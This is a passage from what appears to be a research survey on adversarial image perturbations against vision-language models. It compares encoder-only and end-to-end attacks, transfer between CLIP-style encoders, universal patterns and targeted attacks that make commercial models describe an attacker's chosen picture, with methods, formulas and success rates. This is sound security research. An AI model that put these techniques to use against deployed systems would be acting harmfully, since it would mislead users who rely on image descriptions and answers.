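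Fooling the encoder does change captions and answers, but by very different amounts in different tasks. The next table gives Mei and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 at 4/255, on 500 images per test. TextVQA asks about writing in the picture, VQAv2 asks general questions, and POPE asks whether a particular object is present.

| Test and measure | Clean | CLS token only | VT-Attack | VEAttack |
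|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 25.8 | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 19.8 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| TextVQA (accuracy, %) | 37.1 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | 74.5 | 49.7 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| POPE (F1, %) | 84.5 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 42.8 |

VEAttack removed an average of 94.5% of the COCO score, 75.7% of TextVQA accuracy and 45.2% of VQAv2 accuracy across two sizes of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The paper's abstract misleadingly gives 75.7% as the loss on question answering in general, though the figure is for TextVQA alone. On VQAv2, VT-Attack did much more damage than VEAttack at 4/255, with 1,000 steps instead of 100, but less at 2/255.

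Judging by other caption scores, LLaVA was probably still writing caption-like sentences under attack, but about the wrong things. On COCO at 4/255, its score on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions, fell by 87%. Its score on ROUGE-L, which is based on the words two captions share in the same order, fell by only 46%. Even unrelated captions share a frame such as "a … on a …", which counts towards ROUGE-L.

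These attacks also put much of their effort into patches that the language model makes little use of. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder emphasises most with the 20% that LLaVA emphasises most while writing. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, was 0.112. Two random selections would give about 0.111, so the encoder's emphasis does not predict which patches the language model uses. When the researchers chose patches by their relevance to a description of the image, the overlap rose to 0.223. VT-Attack's changes reached only 41% of the patches most relevant to the description. An attacker who has the victim's own encoder can usually succeed anyway, because the perturbation disturbs the features so strongly.

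An attack can fail completely on models that don't use the encoder it was computed on. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on the encoder of mPLUG-Owl2, a vision-language model with its own version of the image encoder. The perturbations reduced mPLUG-Owl2's COCO score to 9.1, but LLaVA still scored 114.5 and Qwen-VL 131.8 on the same images, close to their clean scores. Perturbations computed on Qwen-VL's encoder cut its score to 19.3 and also barely affected the other models.

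The researchers explain this clear failure to transfer by saying that the encoders became specialised through training inside their own models. As evidence, they show that patch tokens from three encoders form separate clusters when plotted. This is weak support, and the cause remains unclear, because vectors from different networks have no common axes and would form separate clusters whether or not the networks shared weaknesses.

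### Why captions suffer more than answers

Under VEAttack, LLaVA lost nearly all of its caption score but kept about half of its accuracy on VQAv2. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because a caption about the wrong scene gets a CIDEr score near zero, while a model that cannot make out the picture can still guess the answers to many yes-or-no questions. Such a model can seldom guess a word written on a sign, which fits the much larger loss on TextVQA.

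Mei and colleagues offer attention as an explanation instead. In captioning, the output tokens' average attention was 0.10 to the image tokens and 0.35 to the tokens of the user's instruction. In question answering, the figures were 0.08 and 0.47. These differences are in the expected direction, but the one for the image is small, and attention is only a rough measure of how much an answer depends on an input.

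Question answering isn't inherently safer than captioning, either. In the end-to-end attacks on OpenFlamingo at 1/255, the model lost a larger share of its score on OK-VQA than on COCO. Mei and colleagues directly compared tasks on LLaVA at 4/255. They used APGD to compute perturbations through the whole model for one task, then tested the same perturbed images on the other tasks.

| Target of the perturbation | COCO (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
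|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| COCO captions, whole model | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 answers, whole model | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA answers, whole model | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Patch tokens, encoder only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both question-answering tasks, the end-to-end attack computed for the task did more damage than the encoder-only attack, probably because the encoder-only attack doesn't use the correct answer. It removes information about the image, so the language model gives whatever answer the question makes likely, which is often right. An end-to-end attack directly lowers the probability of the correct answer, so the model fails even on questions it could have answered without the image. VT-Attack doesn't fit this explanation well, since it uses no answers and still reduced VQAv2 accuracy to 21.4%. Its perturbations may be so disruptive that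 the model no longer gives the right kind of answer.

For captions, by contrast, the staged attack does more damage than the attack through the whole model. The latter used one human caption, and a model can still produce other correct wordings when one is made improbable. The staged attack works through all five human captions and reduced the COCO score to 3.1.

An end-to-end perturbation computed for one task is also much less effective on another. The images that lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 25.3% reduced the COCO score by less than half. Attackers rarely know what a user will ask, so the encoder-only attack has a practical advantage even when it is weaker on a given question.

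### Does the question protect the answer?

If language models can rely on the question, adding text to the prompt might reduce an attack's effect. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, using the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and two models with a different encoder. Their perturbations pushed the encoder's image embedding away from that of a caption or a phrase such as "a photo of a sheep". They mainly limited the perturbations to 8/255.

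The attacks damaged captions more than answers. The researchers counted a generated caption as a success if it could be matched to one of the image's human captions. Under PGD, LLaVA's success rate fell from 36.58% to 13.1%, and that of another model, InstructBLIP, fell from 37.82% to 1.9%. For question answering, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.43% to 64.38%. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it fell only from 71.59% to 68.77%. Cui and colleagues note that the text of those questions is often enough to find the answer, so corrupting the image has less effect.

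They offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that an attack mainly harms what it targets. After an attack on a photograph of an aeroplane, LLaVA still correctly answered whether the picture was taken at sunset but got the colour of the plane wrong. Across VQAv2, accuracy fell most on questions such as "what animal" and "what colour", and least on questions beginning with "is", "has" or "can". This supports the explanation, but questions in the second group are mostly yes-or-no, so guessing works well on them anyway.

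The second explanation is the context in the prompt. Cui and colleagues asked LLaVA to name the main object in COCO images. PGD reduced its accuracy from 87.51% to 48.25%. When they added a one-sentence description of the object to the prompt, accuracy was 93.74% on clean images and 73.62% on attacked ones.

However, the added sentence described the correct object, so it revealed much of the answer. Under a far stronger attack, the encoder of BLIP2-T5, the third model, classified only 0.01% of the images correctly. With the description in the prompt, the model still named the right object in 98.43% of cases, slightly more often than on clean images. The researchers suspect that it was repeating the description and ignoring the picture.

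They also tried a version that doesn't require knowing the answer. They asked LLaVA about 20 candidate objects one at a time, each with its own description, and chose the one the model was most confident about. Under attack, accuracy on COCO fell from 98.42% to 65.30%, a loss of about a third, compared with 45% for the plain question. On ImageNet the loss was also about a third, compared with 63% for the plain question. Part of the improvement may come from the short list, which always included the correct object.

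Later work suggests that much of the apparent resistance came from a weak attack. Pushing the image embedding away from one phrase leaves other information in the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA kept 49.7% accuracy on VQAv2 when the attack targeted the CLS token, but only 38.4% when it targeted the patch tokens. On TextVQA, the staged end-to-end attack reduced accuracy from 37.1% to zero. Context in the question therefore helps against an attacker who has targeted something else or doesn't know the question, but there is little sign that it helps against one who attacks the answer itself.

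### What an encoder-only attack can dictate

VEAttack and VT-Attack are untargeted, so the attacker cannot choose what the model writes. A targeted attack can pull the patch tokens towards those of a second image x′. If the tokens matched exactly, a model that receives the image only through them would respond to every prompt as if the user had uploaded x′. The attacker would not need to know anything about the language model.

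Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, on two older captioning systems that combined an image classifier with a recurrent language network. They altered each source image so that a hidden layer of the classifier responded as it did to a target image. The system then produced the target image's exact caption in 31.9% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the system and the strength of the perturbation. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for OpenFlamingo, because the perturbations were subject to a different kind of limit from the budgets above. The choice of layer mattered here too, as earlier attacks on the classifier's final output had succeeded in only 22.4% and 34.5% of cases.

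Under a looser criterion that accepts a modest overlap in wording, the success rate rose to between 71.3% and 95.3%. For the target caption "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", a caption about a dog lying on the ground counted as a match, although it omitted the bottle and the colours. The attack transferred the subject of the picture more reliably than the wording.

An exact sentence such as "Please reset your password" is harder to force by attacking only the encoder, because few photographs would lead a model to write it. An attacker could use a picture of those words as the target, but the model might repeat them, describe a sign or answer a question about something else. The end-to-end attack on OpenFlamingo found patch tokens that produce the sentence for every image at 4/255. An encoder-only attacker could also aim for such tokens, but would need access to the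 language model to find them.

Even with full access to a model, an attacker can't force every answer equally easily. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports success rates above 90% for targeted end-to-end attacks on earlier captioning and question-answering models. The attacks tended to fail when the target answer did not fit the question, as a colour would not fit a question about how many people are in the picture.

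## When does an attack on one encoder work on a different model?

The encoder-only attacks on LLaVA used the victim's own encoder, which many attackers can't access. When Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on one model's encoder and tested them on models with other encoders, the captions hardly changed, even at 16/255. Other attacks do work on different models, though usually on only a minority of images.

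### Two conditions

A transferred perturbation has to disturb the victim's encoder (the encoder condition) and then change what the language model writes (the output condition). If E is the event that the victim's encoder is disturbed enough and O the event that the output changes, then

$$P(\text{success})=P(E)\times P(O\mid E)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perturbation disturbs the victim's encoder enough that the caption could change on 60% of images, and that the caption does change on half of those. The attack needs both steps to work, so it succeeds on 30% of images. An attacker with the victim's own encoder would raise the first rate to nearly 100% and succeed on about 50%. Raising both rates to 80% would give a success rate of 64%.

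Studies usually report only the final success rate, so when an attack fails to transfer, readers can seldom tell which condition failed. Comparing two victim models with the same encoder helps, because any difference in their success rates must come from the stages after the encoder.

### Aiming at what a caption describes

Zhang and colleagues attribute weak transfer to models emphasising different parts of an image. The patches emphasised by CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA had an overlap of only 0.112. Overlap was also low between encoders, at 0.156 for SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.095 for SigLIP and a smaller CLIP. A perturbation concentrated on the patches that the surrogate emphasises may therefore miss the ones that matter to the victim model.

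Patches that match a written description of the image overlap more with LLaVA's and are a better target. Hiding them removed more of the content words from captions than hiding the same number of random patches.

Zhang and colleagues built Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) on this finding. A captioning model first writes a sentence about the image. A method called Grad-ECLIP then scores each patch by how much it contributes to CLIP's similarity between image and sentence. The attacker turns these scores into a separate budget for each pixel:

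$$\varepsilon_{ij}=r\,\varepsilon+(1-r)\,\varepsilon\,R^2\,\frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_{x,y}M_{xy}}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the relevance of the pixel, R is the width of the image in pixels, and r is the share of the budget that the attacker spreads evenly. PGD then maximises the sum of three distances:

- The distance between the image's embedding and the sentence's embedding.
- The distance between the perturbed and the clean tokens of the whole image.
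- The distance between the perturbed tokens that belong to a noun phrase, such as "a brown dog", and the average clean token for that phrase. This term is meant to disturb the whole dog and not just a few patches of it.

The attack does not need an especially good caption. Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller BLIP-2 as the captioner changed the attack's success rate on LLaVA from 55.4% to 55.3%.

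In this attack, ε = 8/255 is the average limit across pixels, not the limit for each one. If the relevant region evenly fills a quarter of the image and r is 0.4, pixels inside it may change by up to 22.4/255 and all others by up to 3.2/255. (The paper gives 0.2 as the default for r, but its main results match those it lists for 0.4.) This gives the attack more freedom than a limit of 8/255 on every pixel would.

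The next table gives the share of captions that the attacks spoiled for Flickr30k photographs, with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate. A caption counted as spoiled if another vision-language model judged that it could no longer reasonably describe the original photograph. In a check on 100 examples, four judges all agreed on 82, so the rates are somewhat uncertain.

| Victim | Its image encoder | VT-Attack (%) | GDA, same limit for every pixel (%) | GDA, uneven limits (%) |
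|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0 | 48.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own design | 31.4 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6 | 35.4 | 41.2 |

When every pixel has the same limit, GDA beats VT-Attack by about three points on LLaVA and four on InternVL3, but does not beat it on Qwen2.5-VL. Most of GDA's advantage comes from changing the important parts of the image by much more than 8/255. VT-Attack could not make such large changes, and might have gained as much from them. Zhang and colleagues found GDA's images no more visibly altered than VT-Attack's on most measures of image quality, but a score for a whole image can hide a large change in one part.

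Even so, an attacker with only a public CLIP model spoiled about two in five captions from models whose encoders have a different design. The rate was similar on BLIP-2 (38.6%) and lower on Kimi-VL (33.2%). Computing the perturbation through a whole vision-language model did not help the attack transfer. Schlarmann and Hein's end-to-end attack spoiled 84.4% of captions on BLIP-2, the model used to compute it, but only 26.8% on Qwen2.5-VL and 23.0% on InternVL3.

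### Why does the attack often fail on LLaVA?

LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, so the encoder condition should nearly always hold, but GDA succeeded on only 55% of the images. Its success rate was 99.8% on OpenFlamingo, which also has a ViT-L/14 encoder.

The mismatch between regions can't be the only difference that matters between the surrogate and the victim. Mei and colleagues cut LLaVA's COCO score by 94% at only 4/255 by attacking its own encoder, and LLaVA uses the same patches in that case.

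Image resolution is one likely explanation for the gap. OpenAI released ViT-L/14 in a version for 224 × 224 pixel images and a further-trained version for 336 × 336. OpenFlamingo uses the smaller format and LLaVA-1.5 the larger. If the surrogate was the 224-pixel version, as its plain name suggests, the perturbation had to work on LLaVA-1.5 at a different image size and with different encoder weights. The layer may matter as well, since GDA disturbs the tokens of the encoder's last layer and LLaVA uses those of the second-to-last. The judge's leniency could also account for part of the gap, because it may accept a caption with a few wrong details as a reasonable description. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

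Success on LLaVA fell sharply when the attack used other surrogate encoders. It was 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP, and 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. Using a surrogate from the CLIP family therefore helped little by itself, since the smaller CLIP did only slightly better than SigLIP.

The question-answering results need more caution. On TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL answered 19.4% of questions wrongly with no attack and 58.4% under GDA. But the seven other attacks, some of them far weaker on captions, all raised its error rate to between 52.8% and 56.4%. Attacks this different in design would be unlikely to produce such similar error rates unless something they share caused most of the extra errors. Any noise of this size may make small letters hard to read, and so may shrinking the picture to fit the surrogate. A test with random noise would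 show how much of the loss is due to the attacks. Classification gives clearer evidence of real transfer. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, Qwen2.5-VL's error rate rose from 9.6% to 51.0% under GDA but only to 25.0% under PNA, the weakest-designed rival that kept all patches.

### One pattern for many images and models

GDA computes a new perturbation for every image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed one universal perturbation and tested it on models they had not used to compute it.

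Such a pattern can still depend heavily on one surrogate, as do the perturbations that Yu and colleagues computed on random noise. Yu and colleagues call the part of a perturbation that reflects the surrogate's peculiarities its surrogate-specific bias, and their attack tries to correct for it. Huang and colleagues instead use many surrogates, so that the peculiarities partly cancel out.

In the toy score with 150,528 weights of ±0.001, suppose that each weight has a typical sign and that each model has that sign at 70% of positions, independently of other models. A perturbation computed on one surrogate then matches the signs of the victim's weights at 58% of positions (0.7² + 0.3²) and opposes them at 42%, so it changes the victim's score by only 16% as much as one computed from the victim's own weights.

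An attacker with 15 surrogates can follow the majority at each position, which gives the typical sign 95% of the time. The net effect rises to 36%. However many surrogates the attacker adds, it can't exceed 40%, because the victim itself departs from the typical signs at 30% of positions. The resulting shifts in the victim's score are:

| Weights available to the attacker | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 12/255 |
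|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 0.09 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| 15 surrogates | 0.21 | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| The victim itself | 0.59 | 2.36 | 7.08 |

The photograph of a horse needed a shift of just over 1 to be identified as a giraffe. One surrogate is enough to produce that shift at a budget of 12/255, but 15 surrogates are not enough at 4/255. In this simple model, adding surrogates has a larger effect when the budget is larger, and raising the budget has a larger effect when there are more surrogates.

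### How X-Transfer chooses its surrogates

For k surrogate encoders $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$, X-Transfer looks for the one pattern δ that makes perturbed images least similar to their clean versions, on average over images and encoders:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(\phi_i(x+\delta),\phi_i(x)\big)\right]$$

The perturbation budget was 12/255, three times the level at which an attentive user might notice a change to the image. The attack's objective uses no labels or captions, so it works for encoders with different architectures and embedding lengths.

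Computing gradients through dozens of encoders at every step would be expensive. Huang and colleagues therefore keep a pool of N encoders and use only k of them at a time, choosing those with the highest priority:

$$\text{priority}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between encoder i's clean and perturbed embeddings, so it is high for encoders that the pattern does not yet fool. The second term, in which $n_i$ counts the uses of encoder i and n counts all uses, favours encoders that the procedure has seldom used. Suppose that after 100 uses, encoder A has an average of 0.3 from 40 uses and encoder B has an average of 0.2 from 10. Their priorities are 0.78 and 1.16, so the procedure picks B before A, even though A has so far been harder to fool.

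The pools held 16, 32 or 64 encoders, and the procedure used 4, 8 or 16 of them per step. With a pool of 16, Huang and colleagues report nearly the same success using one encoder per step as using all 16, and the run took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0. The variety of the pool matters far more than the rule for selecting encoders from it. The average success rate was 48.4% with a single fixed surrogate, 66.9% with encoders chosen at random from the pool of 16, and 69.2% with the rule above.

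Those rates are for zero-shot classification by nine CLIP encoders outside the pool. They give the share of clean accuracy that the pattern removed, averaged over eight datasets. With 64 encoders in the pool, the loss rose to 75.6%.

### What the universal pattern does to captions and answers

On vision-language models the same pattern did less damage. Huang and colleagues again measured the loss relative to the clean score, using CIDEr for captions (COCO and Flickr30k) and accuracy for answers (OK-VQA and VizWiz). These are the losses with the pool of 64:

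| Victim | COCO (%) | Flickr30k (%) | OK-VQA (%) | VizWiz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |

The 29.6% loss is a relative drop in LLaVA's captioning score, not the share of captions that were wrong. If the clean score were 115.5, as in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, it would fall to about 81, and the system would still be usable. An attacker could not rely on this pattern to make a particular picture fail, but could add it to every picture in a large stream to degrade the captions overall, without any further computation.

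In this test, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA used the same encoder, with the same weights and a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. The pattern disturbed the encoder in the same way in both models, yet OpenFlamingo lost 53.3% of its COCO score and LLaVA lost 29.6%. The difference must therefore arise after the encoder, in the connection to the language model, the language model itself, or the layer each model reads. This is direct evidence for the output condition. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 also share a type of encoder, and their losses differ even more, although they receive images at different resolutions.

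Which model the output condition favours depends on the task. LLaVA had a smaller loss than OpenFlamingo on captions but lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy on OK-VQA, so the caption result doesn't show that LLaVA is more resistant in general.

A larger pool of surrogate encoders made the attack on captions more effective for all four models. With one surrogate, the loss on COCO was 9.4% for LLaVA and 18.9% for BLIP-2. But on VizWiz, all four models lost slightly more with 32 encoders than with 64, so the benefit of adding encoders may be levelling off, as it does in the toy model.

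Untargeted perturbations mostly look like meaningless noise, but many of these patterns resemble buildings mixed with fragments of writing. CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things, such as cheese. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced patterns that look like those pictures, which suggests that training data shapes the weaknesses encoders share.

### CLIP models that resist each other's attacks

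In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They computed perturbations on one CLIP model, with ten steps of PGD at 1/255, and tested them on CLIP models with other image encoders. None of the models had been adversarially trained, but the target models kept most of their accuracy. On several datasets, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 fell by no more than 20%.

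ALIGN, an image-text model outside the CLIP family, lost even less accuracy. On Caltech256, a set of pictures of everyday objects, its accuracy fell from 81.96% on clean images to 80.65% on images perturbed using CLIP. Fu and colleagues call this resistance "proxy robustness" because they use the resistant model as a proxy, or teacher, when training another.

Fu and colleagues found that CLIP models with a ResNet encoder, an older type of network without patch tokens, resisted perturbations from ViT-B/32 less well than ViT models did, even though their architecture differs more from ViT-B/32's. Good accuracy on clean images predicted resistance better than a difference in architecture. Huang and colleagues similarly found that patterns computed on ViT encoders also worked on ResNets, while patterns computed on ResNets did poorly against ViT encoders.

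X-Transfer's larger budget, 12/255 compared with 1/255, does not seem to explain why it succeeds where these attacks fail. Fu and colleagues repeated their test at 4/255 and 8/255, and the other CLIP models still kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy.

| Study | Surrogates | Budget | What the attack opposes | Accuracy lost by other CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 1 | 4/255 and 8/255 | the correct class | at most 25% |
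| Huang and colleagues | 1 | 12/255 | the clean embedding | 48.4% on average |
| Huang and colleagues | 16 | 12/255 | the clean embedding | 69.2% on average |
| Huang and colleagues | 64 | 12/255 | the clean embedding | 75.6% on average |

The number of surrogate models is the best-supported explanation for the difference between Huang and colleagues' results and those of Fu and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues varied it while keeping the budget and the objective fixed. But it cannot explain the whole difference, since even Huang and colleagues' single-surrogate pattern did more damage than Fu and colleagues found.

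Part of that remaining gap comes from the choice of datasets. Three of the eight in X-Transfer's average (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs) consist mostly of very small pictures that have to be enlarged for CLIP. The single-surrogate pattern removed 78% of the accuracy on those three but only 31% on the other five. That 31% loss at 12/255 is not far above the loss of up to 25% at 8/255. A pool of 64 surrogates raised the loss on the same five datasets to 66%, so most of X-Transfer's success on larger photographs comes from the additional surrogates.

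A larger budget helps an attack that already transfers. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GDA's success on LLaVA rose from 55.4% to 66% when they doubled the average budget to 16/255. A larger budget doesn't help an attack that follows the wrong direction, as the failed transfers of Mei and colleagues at the same budget show. At a very small budget, using additional models to compute an attack may even weaken it against one of them. Fu and colleagues attacked a CLIP model that they had trained to resist perturbations, using the gradients of that model and its teacher together. The model kept 42.48% accuracy, compared with 35.16% when the attack used only the model's own gradients.

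How the objective affects transfer is harder to judge. Waseda and colleagues found that an attack on the class sentence moves an embedding much less than an attack on the embedding itself, so it may also affect other encoders less. Nobody has compared the two with the same surrogate, victims and number of steps. Huang and colleagues compared their simple objective with more elaborate ones designed for CLIP, at the same budget. The best patterns from two of the elaborate attacks, each computed on a single CLIP model, removed 49.8% and 51.6% of accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the simple objective. A pattern computed on three ordinary image classifiers, without any CLIP model, removed 50.8%. At least for universal patterns, the objective made little difference until the researchers added surrogates.

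The number of optimisation steps also differs. Fu and colleagues took ten steps per image, while X-Transfer takes about 1,250 steps to optimise its pattern over the whole of ImageNet in batches of 1,024. Longer optimisation on one surrogate could fit the pattern more closely to that surrogate, but optimising over many images counteracts this, because only directions that work on most of the images remain in the pattern.

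Fu and colleagues also considered why perturbations transfer more easily between ordinary classifiers than between CLIP models. Perturbations computed on one small ResNet reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a classifier with a different architecture, from 92.97% to 14.57%. They conjecture, but did not test, that a fixed list of labels makes classifiers alike, while contrastive training leaves CLIP models more room to differ. X-Transfer shows that CLIP models still have enough in common for an attacker to exploit, so a CLIP model's resistance to a perturbation computed on one surrogate is weak evidence that it would resist one computed on sixteen.

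### From CLIP to detection and segmentation

Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category, often use CLIP too. If such a model keeps CLIP's weights, the encoder condition is easy to meet, and the attack's success depends mainly on how the later layers use the patch tokens. If developers have trained the encoder further for the new task, success also depends on whether its original weaknesses remain.

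*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) showed that attacks on a public CLIP encoder often work on models built on it. The attack pushes the encoder's patch representations of an image away from their clean values. Such perturbations misled more than 20 CLIP-based models across segmentation, detection, captioning and question answering. Unlike X-Transfer, the attack needs a new computation for each image, and the models it misleads are built on the encoder it attacks.

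*Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) tests transfer in the opposite direction, computing perturbations on CLIP-based detection and segmentation models. These often transferred better, including back to the original CLIP, than perturbations computed for image-text retrieval. Detection and segmentation need correct information from every part of the image, so an attack on them has to disturb many patches. A retrieval attack can succeed by changing only the summary vector, and it was also weaker on LLaVA.

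## Do attacks built on open encoders work on commercial models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' weights and the design of the vision components private, as Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. An attacker can therefore only compute a perturbation on open encoders and hope that it transfers to the commercial models.

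Attacks built on open encoders often work on commercial models. In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues made five recent commercial models describe a picture of the attacker's choice in 56% to 81% of cases (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). But these rates depend on perturbations of up to 16/255 and on a lenient definition of success.

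### From Bard to M-Attack

In 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues published one of the first tests of this kind, *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They computed untargeted perturbations on open models and tried them on Bard, then Google's chatbot, and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

Later researchers tried to control what the model describes. They altered an image to move its embedding closer to that of a second picture, the target image. If the attack transfers, the commercial model describes the target image, though the attacker can't choose the wording.

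Yuan and colleagues tested four early attack methods on 100 pairs of images against six commercial models, and none succeeded on more than 1% of the pairs. The method from the Bard study did not succeed on any pair against any of the six models.

M-Attack (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changed this, with a reported success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It uses several CLIP encoders at once to compare random crops of the altered image with the target image. Later attacks build on this method. FOA (2025) also matches local parts of the two images, M-Attack-v2 (2026) averages over more crops to make the computation more stable, and MPCAttack (2026) adds other kinds of encoders besides CLIP.

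### Why the newer attacks transfer better

Using several surrogates helps because their peculiarities partly cancel out, as in the toy score. Yuan and colleagues tested their own method, FRA-Attack, on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It succeeded on an average of 60.0% of pairs with three CLIP surrogates and about 14% with one.

Varying the image while computing the perturbation works in a similar way. A commercial service may resize or recompress an upload, which can defeat a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. Computing the perturbation over many altered copies of the image keeps only the changes that work on most of them. Jia and colleagues vary the brightness and colour balance in their attack, IAU-FOA. Without these variations, its average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

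Local features matter because a perturbation can bring the summary vector close to the target's while the patch tokens still represent the original picture. FOA groups each image's patches and pairs the groups across the two images to minimise the total mismatch, a problem known as optimal transport. Some groups have no good match. For example, if the source image is mostly sky and the target shows a dog, a strict pairing has to match sky with fur. IAU-FOA therefore gives badly matched groups less weight. Matching local features at all added 16.3 percentage points, while reducing the weight of bad matches added only 4.3.

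*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAF-Attack, which also matches features from the middle layers of the surrogates. The attack starts with a coarse version of the target and adds detail in stages. Removing the middle layers reduced its average success on five open and commercial models from 81.4% to 62.8%, while removing the coarse start reduced it only to 77.6%.

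FRA-Attack weakens the fine patterns in the gradient at each step, on the theory that they mostly reflect the surrogate. Nie and colleagues found that fine patterns disturb CLIP most, which is consistent with this theory if the patterns that disturb one encoder most are also the ones that other encoders share least. The filter had a modest benefit, raising the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 from 39.0% to 44.5% but lowering it slightly on Gemini 3 Flash.

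### Spoiling a description

Zhang and colleagues found that direct transfer from a single encoder was less effective on commercial models. They tested Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) and three rival attacks on these models, using three CLIP surrogates and varied views of the image for every attack. The table shows the share of captions that each attack spoiled.

| Victim | Attack from the Bard study (%) | Attack of Cui and colleagues (%) | VT-Attack (%) | GDA (%) |
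|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 52.0 | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.9 | 45.6 | 58.5 | 66.8 |

GDA's rates here are higher than the 55.4% it reached on LLaVA, but GPT-4o is not necessarily easier to attack, because the attack on LLaVA used only one surrogate. Part of GDA's lead over the other attacks probably comes from its uneven budget, as it did on open models.

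It is far easier to make a model describe an image wrongly than to make it give a description the attacker chose. The attack from the Bard study made more than half of GPT-5.4's captions wrong. But in the targeted test by Yuan and colleagues, which allowed larger changes to each pixel, a method from the group behind the Bard study never made GPT-5.4 describe the target.

### Choosing the subject

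Jia and colleagues used 1,000 image pairs per model and a budget of 16/255 for IAU-FOA. GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra are versions of one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5 is from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is from Google.

| Victim | M-Attack-v2 (%) | MPCAttack (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
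| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Average | 41.7 | 45.2 | 66.7 |

On six slightly older commercial models, the attack's average success rate was higher, at 75.0%. But the researchers had chosen some of the attack's settings by measuring its success on those same six models, which an attacker who never queries the victim couldn't do. They didn't use the five models in the table to choose settings, so 66.7% is the better estimate of the attack's success on a model it wasn't tuned on.

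The tests of single components used only 100 pairs, on which the full attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases, about ten points more than on the full set. The success rates in these tests are therefore too high, but the differences between versions of the attack are still informative.

Newer models were not always harder to fool. The attack success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, and from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on the GPT-5.6 models. But on Google's Flash models it rose from 77.6% for version 3.5 to 81.2% for version 3.7.

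Letting a model reason before it answers didn't help much either. Yuan and colleagues tested three commercial models with and without reasoning, and FRA-Attack's success changed by less than three points on each. They suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before reasoning begins, so reasoning cannot recover it.

### How close must the description be?

The studies of IAU-FOA, PRAF-Attack and FRA-Attack score success in nearly the same way. The victim describes both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rates the similarity $s_i$ of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The success rate at a threshold t is the share of the n pairs that reach it:

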